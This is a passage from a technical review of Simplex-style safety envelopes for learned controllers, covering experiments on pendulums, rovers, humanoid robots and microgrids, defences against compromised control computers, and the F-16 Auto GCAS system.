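Networks trained with replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in every test run, while those trained with penalties never did. In the replacement method, the algorithm learned only from the command that reached the plant, so its training data did not show that its own proposal was bad. These networks had come to depend on the envelope. An operator would have noticed this from a count of rejected commands, but not from the pendulum's behaviour during training alone.

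Every network in the comparison trained with an envelope, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with one is worse than training without one. The penalty method also restarted the pendulum from a random state after each bad command. This gave the network more varied experience, which may explain part of the method's advantage. The comparison appears to use only one training run for each combination of algorithm and response, although results in deep reinforcement learning often vary a lot between runs.

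The microgrid network provides some further support. It was trained with a large penalty for commands that would trigger a switch, and it triggered no switches in its 300 ordinary runs. But penalties can also hinder learning, as they did in the grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues.

### Tests on physical machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied safety envelopes to two physical machines. The safety software ran on the same computer as the neural network but was isolated from it. One machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod attached to the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network trained in simulation balanced the rod, with a conventional linear controller as the fallback. The monitor computed an index that is 0 when the rod is upright and at rest, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should be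 able to recover. In the published trace, a strong push raised the index, the fallback steadied the rod, and the network took over again.

The monitor checked only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next state too, but they left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was conservative. They write that the omission never caused a problem in extensive experiments, but don't give the number of runs.

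The other machine was a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. Its network steered it down a 20-metre corridor, while the envelope used a laser scanner to limit the rover's speed near obstacles and stop it if it got too close. The rover stopped in time when the researchers drove it towards a wall at nearly top speed. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the envelope triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

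Protection at the sides was weaker. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so side zones large enough for top speed would have caused many false stops. Nesti and colleagues made them smaller and relied on the network's output, which couldn't exceed 1 m/s. Safety at the sides therefore depended partly on the controller that the envelope was supposed to make safe. In another run, they doubled the network's speed commands. The rover wove toward the walls and the envelope slowed it several times, but it finished the course without a safety stop.

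These tests included wheel slip and real computing delays, which simulations often leave out. But the results are mostly individual traces, without a violation rate or the share of time under override.

### Humanoid robots with noisy or late readings

Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in the preprint *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, compared six filters that alter commands. They used a simulated humanoid robot that had to reach goals with its arms without hitting obstacles. They counted collision steps, the time steps in which some part of the robot overlapped an obstacle, so one long contact counts many times.

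In the basic test, which they repeated with three random seeds, the sliding-mode filter had the fewest collision steps. The potential-field filter, which pushes the robot away from obstacles as if by a repulsive force, had the most but kept the arms closest to their goals. The order changed when they varied the number of obstacles:

| Filter | Collision steps, 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
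|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |

Three of the filters did better with 30 obstacles than with 15, so the obstacles' positions probably mattered as well as their number. More obstacles also made the robot worse at its task. When the number increased from 5 to 30, the robot's average distance from the goals rose by 42% with the sliding-mode filter and 131% with the potential-field filter.

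Ghosh and colleagues then corrupted the distances that the filters received while leaving the simulated robot and obstacles unchanged. With random noise, the potential-field filter quickly got worse, while the safe set algorithm remained fairly safe. With readings up to ten steps old, the filters' results differed less. The potential-field filter had the fewest collision steps, and the safe set algorithm had the most at the longest delay. An engineer who expects late readings could therefore choose a worse filter by relying on a noise test.

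The barrier guarantee assumes that a permitted command always exists, which is harder to ensure for a humanoid with obstacles all around it. Some runs repeatedly printed "No Solution" because the filter had found no command that met all its constraints. Ghosh and colleagues didn't count these messages, so it isn't clear how many collisions resulted from these failures. The study covers one task, and each seed often took several hours to run, which limited the number of tests. Its rankings are therefore weak evidence about which filter is best, though they do give good evidence that the best choice depends on the disturbance.

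### Envelopes that block the task

Some envelopes prevent accidents by stopping the car far too often. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to fix this problem in Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars. Perception Simplex uses a simple laser-based detector to check for obstacles that the car's learned vision system has missed, and brakes the car to a full stop if it finds one. The detector doesn't know where the lanes are, so the car also stops for a missed obstacle in the next lane.

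In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer sends the obstacle's position to the learned planner to get a new plan before braking. The car follows the new plan only if it passes the safety check, and otherwise brakes. This keeps the original guarantee, provided that the car still has room to stop after waiting for the new plan.

The other, more controversial change lets the safety layer use lane positions from the learned system to determine its response to an obstacle. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. Envelopes normally exclude such unverified information because an error could make the safety layer ignore a real danger.

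Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles survives if lane detection is correct and neither detector uses the other's output. If both detectors fail, the probability of a dangerous failure is

$$f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3,$$

where $f_1$ is the probability that the lane error is dangerous by itself, $f_2$ is the probability that the missed obstacle is dangerous without a safety layer, and $f_3$ is the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. With invented values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 46%. Perception Simplex would have a risk of 10% in the same situation, and a car with no safety layer 82%.

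They argue that a car with wrong lane positions is already unsafe, much like a car with broken brakes, so no envelope of this kind covers that case. The argument is reasonable if the two detectors rarely fail together. But in their test system, both outputs come from one learned model using the same camera and laser data. Heavy rain could affect both at once, and the proof's definition of independence doesn't rule out a shared cause.

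Synergistic Simplex was reportedly less cautious than the older design in simulations with stationary obstacles, clear weather and working sensors. The two changes were tested in separate simulators because the driving model in the main one couldn't accept new constraints.

### Evidence on rapid switching

Most of the switching designs use hysteresis to limit rapid switching. The microgrid tests give the clearest measure of how much this delays the return to the learned controller. When Damare and colleagues required the voltage to look safe for four steps ahead instead of two, the fallback stayed in control about twice as long, but still for well under a tenth of a second. Phan and colleagues found that the exact setting made little difference in their experiments. On the Furuta pendulum, the fallback kept control until the index had fallen from 1 to 0.1, a value that Nesti and colleagues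 chose by experiment.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) use a dwell time for a delivery robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. They report that in simulation the robot stayed safe and performed about as well as with standard path-tracking methods, and that preliminary field tests support this. With a dwell time, the fallback is in charge for more of the time when the learned controller makes frequent mistakes. If the learned controller proposes one bad command in every 100 steps it controls, and the fallback then takes over for 20 steps, the fallback is in charge for a sixth of the time.

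The microgrid, rover and pendulum studies show that a system can switch back and forth between controllers without trouble. None of them reports a comparison without hysteresis, so they don't show how much rapid switching the hysteresis prevented.

### Rare failures, shared errors and ageing

The 10,000 rover runs amount to about 39 hours of driving. Even if none ended in a collision, they would show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is at most about one per 13 hours. Such tests cannot come close to establishing commercial aviation's threshold of one failure in a billion hours.

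Searching for failures finds them more efficiently than ordinary runs do. The microgrid's 300 ordinary runs revealed no bad commands, while the search found 19 states that caused them. That search looked only for bad commands from the network, and a search for states in which the envelope itself fails would be a harder test of the safety claim.

An error in the plant model can also go unnoticed if the simulator contains the same error. In the F-16 tests, the decision module checked its plans with the same equations that moved the simulated aircraft. This is why 15 aircraft could pass with half a foot to spare, a margin that a real gust of wind would immediately use up.

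The microgrid study is better in this respect. Damare and colleagues derived the switching rule from a simplified model and tested it on RTDS, which also simulates the transmission lines. The two models' voltages differed by at most 0.08% with the solar panels alone, but by up to about 0.3% with all three sources. In the test with the rising voltage, the switch happened at 0.46% below the limit, so a difference of 0.3% would use up most of a margin that size. They also based the simplified model partly on the RTDS model, so the two could contain the same mistakes.

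None of these experiments lasted long enough for equipment to wear out. The rover's speed limits came from braking tests on one slippery floor, and worn tyres could make its stopping distance longer than the envelope allows. On a real grid with a good learned controller, the fallback could go unused for months, so operators would have to run it regularly to find its faults.

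## Simplex designs for a compromised control computer

In the proofs and tests so far, the learned controller could send the plant any command but couldn't interfere with the envelope. The decision module ran on time, and the fallback took over whenever the decision module called it. An attacker who breaks into the control computer may be able to interfere with the envelope, because it is software too.

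### Why ordinary Simplex doesn't stop an attacker

Early Simplex systems ran the learned controller, the fallback and the decision module as programs on one computer. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) point out that the safety of these systems therefore also depended on the operating system. A faulty controller usually does not interfere with other programs, but an attacker with administrator rights can stop or alter any of them. In a server hall at 26 °C, for example, malware could shut down the decision module and turn off the cooling, and the hall would reach 32 °C six minutes later. The malware could also send the decision module a constant reading of 26 °C, prevent the fallback from starting, or replace the fallback's commands to the valves.

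Their example of a real attack is Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed the industrial controllers that set the speed of certain motors. In one sequence it drove a motor at 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The normal range was 807 to 1,210 Hz.

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018) object in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* that Simplex designs assume only part of the software will misbehave, which isn't a reasonable assumption about an attacker. A security design needs a threat model, which states what the attacker controls and what stays intact. Most of the designs below assume a remote attacker who can take over the main computer's software but can't physically reach the equipment. They differ mainly in how they protect the parts that must keep working.

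### A separate processor that also checks timing

The most direct protection is to put the fallback and decision module on separate hardware. System-Level Simplex moved them to their own processor. The later Secure System Simplex Architecture (S3A) also checks how long the main computer's programs take to run.

The 2013 version of *S3A*, by Mohan, Bak and colleagues, describes a prototype that balances an inverted pendulum. The prototype's trusted processor is an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. The FPGA reads the sensors and selects which command reaches the motor, so the main computer cannot send commands to the motor directly. The design assumes that no attacker can reconfigure the chip.

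The timing check works because simple control programs do nearly the same calculation each time, and injected code usually makes them take longer. The main computer sends the trusted processor a short message at the start and end of each calculation, and more messages while it is idle. The trusted processor switches to the fallback if a calculation is too long or too short, or starts too early or too late. Without the idle messages, an attacker could let the controller run normally and run their own code between calculations.

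Mohan and colleagues imitated malicious code by adding a loop of arithmetic to the control program. Even the shortest loop moved the program outside its normal timing range. They also sent the motor the voltage that would topple the pendulum fastest, and a check of the plant's state alone took five control steps, or 100 milliseconds, to respond. They conclude that the plant stays safe even if an attacker defeats the timing check.

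### What the 0.6-microsecond figure means

Both versions of the paper wrongly state in the abstract that S3A detects an intrusion within 0.6 microseconds. In the body, that figure is the smallest change in running time that the check can detect, and detection can take up to 5.7 microseconds.

The control calculation normally takes between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds. The timing of messages between the two processors also varies slightly, so the trusted processor accepts any time from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds. If the end message hasn't arrived by 5.7 microseconds, the trusted processor raises the alarm.

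Those limits also suggest that 0.6 microseconds is an optimistic threshold. A calculation that normally takes 4.8 microseconds could take 0.6 microseconds longer and still finish within the limit, at 5.4 microseconds. An attacker could add up to 0.9 microseconds to the fastest runs without triggering an alarm.

The comparison with ordinary Simplex contains another discrepancy. The text gives 100 milliseconds for the plant-state check, but the table of results gives 10. The text is probably right, because the pendulum's controller runs 50 times a second and five steps take 100 milliseconds. If so, the timing check is about 17,500 times as fast as the plant-state check.

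That speed gives an early warning, but the guarantee still comes from the plant-state check. The timing check can't detect an attack that leaves the timing unchanged. For example, replacing a neural network's weights with harmful ones wouldn't change the number of calculations it does. The timing messages also come from the computer that may be compromised, so an attacker could try to imitate them. Mohan and colleagues suggest letting the trusted processor read the main processor's instruction count directly.

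False alarms are also a problem. Some harmless runs in the prototype took much longer than usual because several devices were competing for the same data connection, even though the researchers had disabled interrupts and turned off a neighbouring processor core. They expect run times to vary less on dedicated real-time hardware. Run times for a large neural network on an ordinary operating system would probably vary more.

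### Restarting before the attacker can do damage

Abdi and colleagues use one control board and a small external timer instead of two full processors. Their design relies on the plant's inertia. Even an attacker with complete control needs some time to push the plant past its limits, so the board restarts before that time runs out. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The timer resets the board.
2. The board loads a clean copy of its software from read-only memory and keeps its network and other outside connections closed.
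3. The fallback controls the plant while another program calculates how long the plant would stay recoverable under the worst possible commands.
4. The board subtracts the restart time and the time spent calculating, and sends the result to the timer.
5. The board opens its connections and starts the main controller.

The timer accepts one setting per cycle and ignores any others until it has reset the board, so an attacker who breaks in after step 5 can't cancel or postpone the next restart. The timer is the design's root of trust. In the prototype, it was a low-cost microcontroller connected to the board's reset pin.

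Step 3 uses reachability analysis. If $x$ is the current state and $U$ is the full range of actuator commands, a time $\lambda$ is safe if

$$\mathrm{Reach}_{\le\lambda}(x,U) \subseteq S, \qquad \mathrm{Reach}_{=\lambda}(x,U) \subseteq T_\alpha.$$

Here $S$ is the safe set, and $T_\alpha$ contains the states from which the fallback can reach its certified region within time $\alpha$ without breaking a limit. The condition requires that no sequence of commands can break a limit within $\lambda$, and that the fallback can still recover when $\lambda$ ends. The program searches for a large $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, and each search stops after 50 milliseconds. If it finds no suitable value, the fallback keeps control and the search starts again. An attack that pushes the plant close to its limits therefore makes the next protected interval longer.

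For the server hall, suppose the protected interval ends at 26 °C, a restart takes one minute, and the fallback cooling takes three minutes to start. The worst an attacker can do is turn the cooling off immediately. The hall can go six minutes without cooling before it reaches 32 °C, and the restart and start-up use four of them:

$$\frac{32-26}{1.0} - 1 - 3 = 2\ \text{minutes}.$$

The untrusted software can therefore run for two minutes. The timer resets the board when the temperature is 28.0 °C, the clean software calls the fallback at 29.0 °C, and the temperature peaks at 32.0 °C. The temperature-only switching rule used the same arithmetic, but it fixed the time between checks and solved for the temperature.

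The table also gives the share of time the learned controller would run without an attack, assuming a constant temperature, valves that hold their last setting during a restart, and a very short protected interval.

| Temperature | Time untrusted software may run | Share of time it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 6 min | 86% |
| 24 °C | 4 min | 80% |
| 26 °C | 2 min | 67% |
| 27 °C | 1 min | 50% |
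| 28 °C | 0 | 0% |

If new servers heat the hall by 1.2 °C a minute, a two-minute run from 26 °C could end with a peak of 33.2 °C, so the correct limit is one minute. The plant model also has to cover everything the attacker can influence. If the compromised computer can assign work to the servers, the attacker can raise the heating rate, so the calculation has to use the highest rate they could cause.

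### The helicopter and warehouse tests

Abdi and colleagues tested the design on a real laboratory helicopter, a bench-mounted, two-motor device that can rise, tilt and travel. They also tested it on a simulated warehouse, with a computer simulating the temperature and a real control board running the software.

In the tests, the attacker was assumed to have already broken in. On the helicopter, one attack stopped the main controller, another gave it false readings from inside the computer, and a third switched off the motors as soon as each protected interval ended. The helicopter never hit the surface below it. In the warehouse attack, the room started at 25 °C with the outside at 45 °C, and the malicious controller ran both heaters at full power. The board restarted before the room reached its 30 °C limit, and the fallback controller cooled the room again. The paper doesn't give the number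 of runs.

The helicopter is a hard case because it can become unrecoverable quickly. Even from its best state, it stayed recoverable for only 1.23 seconds under the worst commands, and a restart took up to 0.39 seconds of that. The main controller ran 51.2% of the time, averaged over the states in which it could run. Under the attack that switched off the motors, the helicopter spent most of its time restarting or recovering and made no progress along its route.

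For the warehouse, the main controller ran 99.9% of the time. The longest safe window was 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters. That figure may be unreliable, because the paper gives the permitted range as 20 to 30 °C but calculates the window for a room at 40 °C. Still, a building's temperature changes much more slowly than a helicopter's height, so restarts take up a much smaller share of the warehouse controller's time.

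### Isolation within one processor

A processor with a trusted execution environment can protect part of its software without restarting. Abdi and colleagues built a second version of their system using one such environment, ARM's TrustZone, which divides a processor into a secure and a non-secure part. Software in the non-secure part can't read or change the secure memory. The fallback and the safety calculation ran in the secure part, which could interrupt everything else at the scheduled time.

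Switching between the two parts took less than 12 microseconds, compared with 390 milliseconds for a restart. On the helicopter, the main controller ran 85.1% of the time instead of 51.2%, and could operate in a much larger range of states. The real gain is probably larger than the difference between those percentages, because the 85.1% average includes difficult states where the restarting version couldn't run its main controller at all. The warehouse gained almost nothing. In the server hall, an instant switch would let the run that starts at 26 °C last three minutes instead of two.

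However, an attacker can remain in the non-secure part indefinitely. Abdi and colleagues therefore added a 0.1% chance of a restart at each protected interval. With intervals about a second apart, the system restarts every 17 minutes on average. If the intervals were an hour apart, as they could be in the warehouse, the average wait would be about six weeks. The plant would stay safe during that time but might do no useful work, so a slow plant needs a different restart rule.

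*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) also uses TrustZone, but checks the controller's output instead of calculating a safe window. The secure part receives the sensor data first, stores the controller's settings, and compares each command with bounds from a model of normal operation. If a command falls outside those bounds, a recovery policy takes over. In its threat model, the attacker can change the controller's code, settings, target or output.

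Longari and colleagues tested this on an antilock braking controller and report that it mitigated several types of attack with negligible computing overhead. The time to detect an attack depended strongly on how far the false command was from the correct one. This is a weakness compared with checking recoverability, because a small change can do harm if it lasts long enough. Bounds on the normal behaviour of a neural network may also be hard to write, whereas the recoverable set doesn't depend on the learned controller. Abdi and colleagues had already run a fallback inside TrustZone in 2018, although Longari and colleagues believe theirs is the first use of trusted execution in systems of this kind.

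They also explain why the whole controller shouldn't go into the secure part. More code there would be harder to verify, and every update would give attackers another possible way in. Both problems would be worse for a learned controller, which is complicated and may need frequent retraining.

Nesti and colleagues separated the software on their pendulum and rover with a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating systems and divides the hardware between them. The neural network ran under a general-purpose operating system, and the monitor and fallback ran in a separate domain. Engineers can then use the large software libraries that neural networks need without adding them to the trusted code. The hypervisor has to be correct, though, and it can't easily isolate every hardware resource that the domains share. Abdi and colleagues warn that on many commercial chips, software with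 enough privileges on one core can change the power and clock settings for the whole system.

The rover also shows that a design can be adequate for faults but not for attacks. Its protection at the sides relied on the network's own speed limit. An attacker who controlled the network's software could ignore that limit, so the trusted part of the system would have to enforce it.

### Attacks that survive a restart

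A restart removes malware from working memory, but the computer could load it again if the attacker has changed the stored software. Abdi and colleagues avoid this by storing the software in read-only memory, which nobody can update without physical access. That would be inconvenient for engineers who want to retrain a learned controller and update it remotely.

Secure boot allows updates but checks the stored software. The developers sign each version with a private key. When the computer starts, a small program in read-only memory checks the signature with the matching public key and does not load altered software. *Secure Reboots for Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Banerjee, Hounsinou and colleagues, 2022) combines secure boot with regular restarts. A separate safety unit triggers each restart through a hardware signal and controls the plant until the main unit is ready again.

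They report an overhead as low as 0.08%. This is the largest drop, compared with ordinary restarts, in the share of tasks that met their deadlines at typical processor loads. They calculated it for randomly generated sets of tasks, using restart times measured on their board. The secure restart itself took about 0.6% longer than an ordinary one, because checking the signature added 0.029 seconds to a restart of 5.05 seconds.

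The comparison also leaves out the disruption that any restart causes. A restart ends every task in progress, and Banerjee and colleagues found that the time between restarts affected missed deadlines far more than the signature check did. More frequent restarts cause more missed deadlines but give an attacker less time. The researchers recommend restarting when the cycles of the most important tasks end together, so that fewer of those tasks lose their work. A five-second restart would matter little in a server hall, but the laboratory helicopter would crash unless a separate unit controlled it during the restart.

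A valid signature shows that the software is what the developers released, but that software may still contain the flaw that let the attacker in, and the attacker can use it again after the restart. YOLO, a 2019 design, tries to make this harder by restarting very often and changing the software's layout each time. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the changes can affect configuration files, memory locations and the state of the hardware. An attack that relies on a particular memory address may then fail after the next restart. But this only makes a repeat attack less likely, and an attacker can exploit a flaw in the program's logic with any memory layout. Abdi and colleagues note that the restart times in an earlier design of this type were chosen by experiment, without a formal safety analysis.

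### Controllers that crash when attacked

Changing the memory layout can also help detect attacks, because an attack written for one layout often crashes a program that has a different one. BFT++ (Byzantine fault tolerant++) uses such crashes as an alarm in systems that already have several controllers. Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues (2022) explain how it works in *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee*.

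One controller is a backup that receives its inputs through a delay buffer. The others receive the inputs immediately and are built to crash when an attacker tries to exploit them. If they crash, the system empties the buffer before the malicious input reaches the backup, then uses the backup to restore the others. In practical versions, the crash comes within two control cycles and the buffer holds more than two cycles of input.

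This is much faster than waiting for a full restart, but it needs redundant controllers, and the attack must cause a crash before the buffer passes the input on. Otherwise, the backup can be compromised too. The plant also has to tolerate the time until the crash plus the time needed to restore the controllers. Niu and colleagues represent BFT++, Simplex and restart-based designs in one mathematical framework, which can also allow a limited time outside the normal range. They tested it on a model of a Boeing 747's sideways motion.

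Without a redundant controller, a crash can trigger a complete restart. *Verifying Safety for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems via Reactive Software Restart*, by Niu, Sahabandu and colleagues, divides each cycle into three periods. First, the computer takes time $\eta$ to restart. The controller then works correctly for at least time $\tau$ while the attacker tries to break in. Finally, the attacker controls the plant for up to time $\phi$ before the controller crashes.

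The main theorem requires the controller to regain all the safety margin lost in the other two periods before the attacker breaks in again. With the server hall's usual heating and cooling rates, and cooling that acts immediately, the condition is

$$0.5\tau \ge 1.0(\phi+\eta).$$

If the attacker has control for two minutes and the restart takes one, the hall warms by 3.0 °C and then needs six minutes of full cooling to recover. A hall that starts at 29 °C would peak at 32 °C in every cycle. If the attacker could break in again after only four minutes of cooling, each cycle would leave the hall 1.0 °C warmer than the last, and it would reach 33 °C in the second cycle.

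These restarts happen only after an attack or a fault, so they interrupt the main controller less often than scheduled ones. But the guarantee assumes a minimum break-in time, which is hard to justify for an attacker who has already succeeded once. The scheduled restarts of Abdi and colleagues don't need this assumption. In that design, the fallback keeps control, with outside connections closed, until the plant has enough margin to withstand another attack, even one that succeeds immediately.

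### What has to stay intact

None of these designs protects a fully compromised computer. They differ in how much attacker control they tolerate and in what must keep working.

| Design | What the attacker may control | What must stay intact |
|---|---|---|
| S3A | All software on the main computer | The separate processor and its links to the sensors and actuators |
| Scheduled restart | All software between protected intervals | The stored software, the timer and the reset connection |
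| TrustZone version | All software in the non-secure part | The processor's isolation and the secure software |
| Hypervisor | The operating system that runs the neural network | The hypervisor and the domain with the fallback |
| CyFence | The controller's code, settings and output | The processor's isolation, the output check and the sensor network |
| Secure reboot | All software on the main unit, including its stored copy | The signature check, its key and the separate safety unit |
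| BFT++ | The controllers with undelayed inputs | The delayed backup, the buffer and the crash alarm |
| Restart after a crash | All software from the break-in until the crash | The stored software and the crash mechanism |

Mohan and colleagues argue that the trusted processor, like the fallback in ordinary Simplex, can stay simple because it only has to keep the plant safe. But simplicity doesn't protect it from an attacker with physical access. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a preprint that classifies faults and attacks in computer-controlled machines, mentions attacks that disturb a microcontroller's voltage or clock so that it skips instructions. Such an attack on the restart timer could prevent the restart that the design depends on.

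Most of these designs also assume that a sensor reading is correct when it reaches the trusted part of the system, and can protect it only from then on. Abdi and colleagues exclude outside interference with the sensors from the attacks they consider, and Longari and colleagues treat messages from the sensor network as trustworthy. Bulusu describes an attack, RockDrone, in which a sound makes a drone's motion sensor vibrate and give false readings. These readings can cause intact software to crash the drone. Protection against falsified measurements requires extra or trusted sensors.

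The trusted part also protects only against the dangers it checks for. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that Simplex wouldn't have stopped Stuxnet from damaging the motors unless the decision module had a rule against driving them at the speeds Stuxnet used. In the server hall, an attacker could keep the temperature below 28 °C while switching a compressor on and off every few seconds until it broke. To prevent this, the trusted part would have to enforce a rule about how often the compressor can switch.

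An attacker can also keep a plant from doing its job without making it unsafe. If malware took over the hall's computer after every protected interval and the fallback cooled the hall back to 26 °C each time, each 18-minute cycle would include two minutes under the attacker's control, one minute of restarting and 15 minutes under the fallback. The servers could keep working, so the main loss would be the electricity that the learned controller normally saves. The helicopter's fallback can only hold it steady, so the same kind of attack stops its mission.

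Bulusu classifies each problem by its origin, by the part of the system where it first appears, and by whether it changes values, timing or the accuracy of the model. He argues that no single defence covers every combination. For example, a monitor that checks whether a program follows its intended path does nothing against a false sensor signal. He also lists four gaps across the field: attacks that change the plant's physical behaviour, learned controllers without stability guarantees, differences between formal models and the software that actually runs, and too little evidence for investigators after a failure. Envelopes help most with learned controllers that lack stability guarantees. Restarts could leave investigators with even less evidence, because each one erases working memory. Operators who want to know how an attacker got in would need to save a record before the restart, in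 storage that the attacker can't alter.

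## Flight tests and vehicles in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a safety envelope, has been in everyday use on F-16 fighters since late 2014. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes the controls, pulls it up and hands control back. It normally overrides a human pilot, so its record supports the runtime assurance architecture but not any claim about learned controllers.

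Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious after a hard turn. *Auto GCAS*, an account by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that warnings didn't solve the problem because pilots learn to ignore them. A warning has to leave the pilot time to react, so it often sounds when nothing is wrong. It also can't help a pilot who has passed out.

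Engineers built the first version in the mid-1980s to make it safer to test an automated attack system on an experimental F-16. Its original purpose was therefore to protect against an automated controller, although its service record comes from flights with human pilots. The first version used radar to measure the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it couldn't detect a hill ahead. In 1992 the engineers replaced the radar measurement with a digital terrain map and the aircraft's GPS position.

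### Predicting the recovery

Griffin and colleagues describe a calculation that the system repeats throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
2. It selects the part of the map that matters. This is a fan in front of the aircraft, which bends into a turn and becomes an octagon in a steep dive.
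3. It divides that area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain.
4. It lays the predicted path over the side view. If they touch anywhere, the recovery starts.

This is the backup-trajectory idea behind some barrier filters, used here to switch controllers instead of adjusting commands. Keeping only the highest point in each strip is conservative, because a peak off to one side is treated as if it were straight ahead. The system also checks only one escape manoeuvre, so it may interrupt a pilot who could have turned away from a ridge.

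A simplified formula shows how much height a recovery needs. At a constant speed $v$, a pull-up at $n$ times gravity from a dive at angle $\gamma$ loses

$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}.$$

For an invented aircraft flying at 1,000 feet a second (about 590 knots) that takes one second to roll level, the results are:

| Dive angle | Lost while rolling level | Lost in the 5 g pull-up | Total |
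|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 174 ft | 118 ft | 292 ft |
| 30° | 500 ft | 1,023 ft | 1,523 ft |
| 50° | 766 ft | 2,656 ft | 3,422 ft |

The main advantage of an automatic system over an alarm is that it can act later, because it doesn't have to allow for a pilot's reaction time. In the steepest dive, a pilot who needs two seconds to react would need a warning about 1,500 feet above the point where an automatic recovery has to start.

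### How late a recovery can start

Pilots will switch off an envelope that interrupts them too often, and F-16 pilots have that option, so the designers measured how late a recovery must start for pilots not to find it annoying. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the tests. Pilots flew toward terrain in various conditions and pulled up at their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

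The nuisance budget is the time between that limit and the last moment at which the strongest possible recovery would still clear the ground. The trigger has to fall within it. Earlier designs used height above the ground, which is a poor measure because, as the table shows, 500 feet is plenty in a 10° dive and far too little in a 30° one. Lyons and colleagues report that a time limit works for all aircraft, because the predicted recovery already includes what each aircraft can do.

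The budget has to cover every error in the map, the position and the prediction. With a budget of 1.5 seconds, the invented aircraft would have about 1,150 feet of height to spare in a 50° dive but only 260 feet in a 10° dive. A fixed safety margin of 100 feet would use up 0.13 seconds of the budget in the steep dive and 0.58 seconds in the shallow one. Unwanted recoveries are therefore hardest to avoid in low, shallow flight.

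Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They liked the recovery manoeuvre too, because it was the one they had learned in training. Two arrows on the cockpit display move toward each other as a recovery gets closer, so the recovery doesn't surprise the pilot.

### When part of the system fails

Griffin and colleagues rank three requirements for the collision-avoidance system: first do no harm, then do not interfere with the mission, then prevent collisions. If a recovery might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, the system goes inactive.

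This ordering also affects which parts engineers have to certify most strictly. The part that commands the recovery runs on redundant flight-control hardware and has to meet flight-safety standards. The prediction and the terrain scan can run on ordinary avionics without a backup. Integrity monitors inside the flight-control system check whether the prediction and the scan are working well enough for a recovery to be safe.

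The design makes a dangerous false recovery less likely, but a single fault can remove the protection. On 6 January 2026, Taiwan lost an F-16V that did not have Auto GCAS. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the pilot had reported a mission-computer malfunction that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. In *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te warns against blaming the loss on the missing system. He says Auto GCAS takes its data from the same computer, so it couldn't have acted if that computer had failed. If he is right, the fault that disoriented the pilot could also have disabled Auto GCAS had it been installed. A learned controller and its monitor are open to the same kind of failure if both rely on a single thermometer.

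Taiwan's aircraft lack the system because older F-16s have analog flight computers with no software to modify. Griffin and colleagues solved this by putting a new digital processor in the spare slot of each of the computer's four redundant branches. The processors add their recovery commands to the signals from the pilot's stick and pedals, upstream of the circuits that keep the aircraft stable. Because those circuits stay unchanged, engineers have less to recertify. They had modified two computers by 2012, but progress since then has been slow. NOWnews reports that Taiwan's defence minister promised to finish installation by the end of 2027, while FlightGlobal cites reports that give 2028.

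### What the flight tests covered

The main flight tests of automatic ground collision avoidance ended in 2010. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* reports more than 141 flight hours and 1,600 automatic recoveries. Air Combat Command, which oversees the US Air Force's fighter units, counts 103 flights and 1,670 recoveries "without a single failure".

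If the recoveries were independent and typical of those in service, 1,670 successes would mean, with 95% confidence, that at most about one recovery in 560 fails. Neither condition holds exactly. The crews flew planned profiles, many copied from past accidents, with healthy equipment and alert pilots. However, the tests used the real aircraft, sensors and terrain map instead of a simulator.

The tests were also supposed to measure unwanted recoveries during low flying, but 141 hours is too short to measure a rare event. Even if there were none, the results would be consistent with one every 47 hours. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions later changes to the predictions, recoveries and altitude margins, intended to protect against more crashes and reduce unwanted activations.

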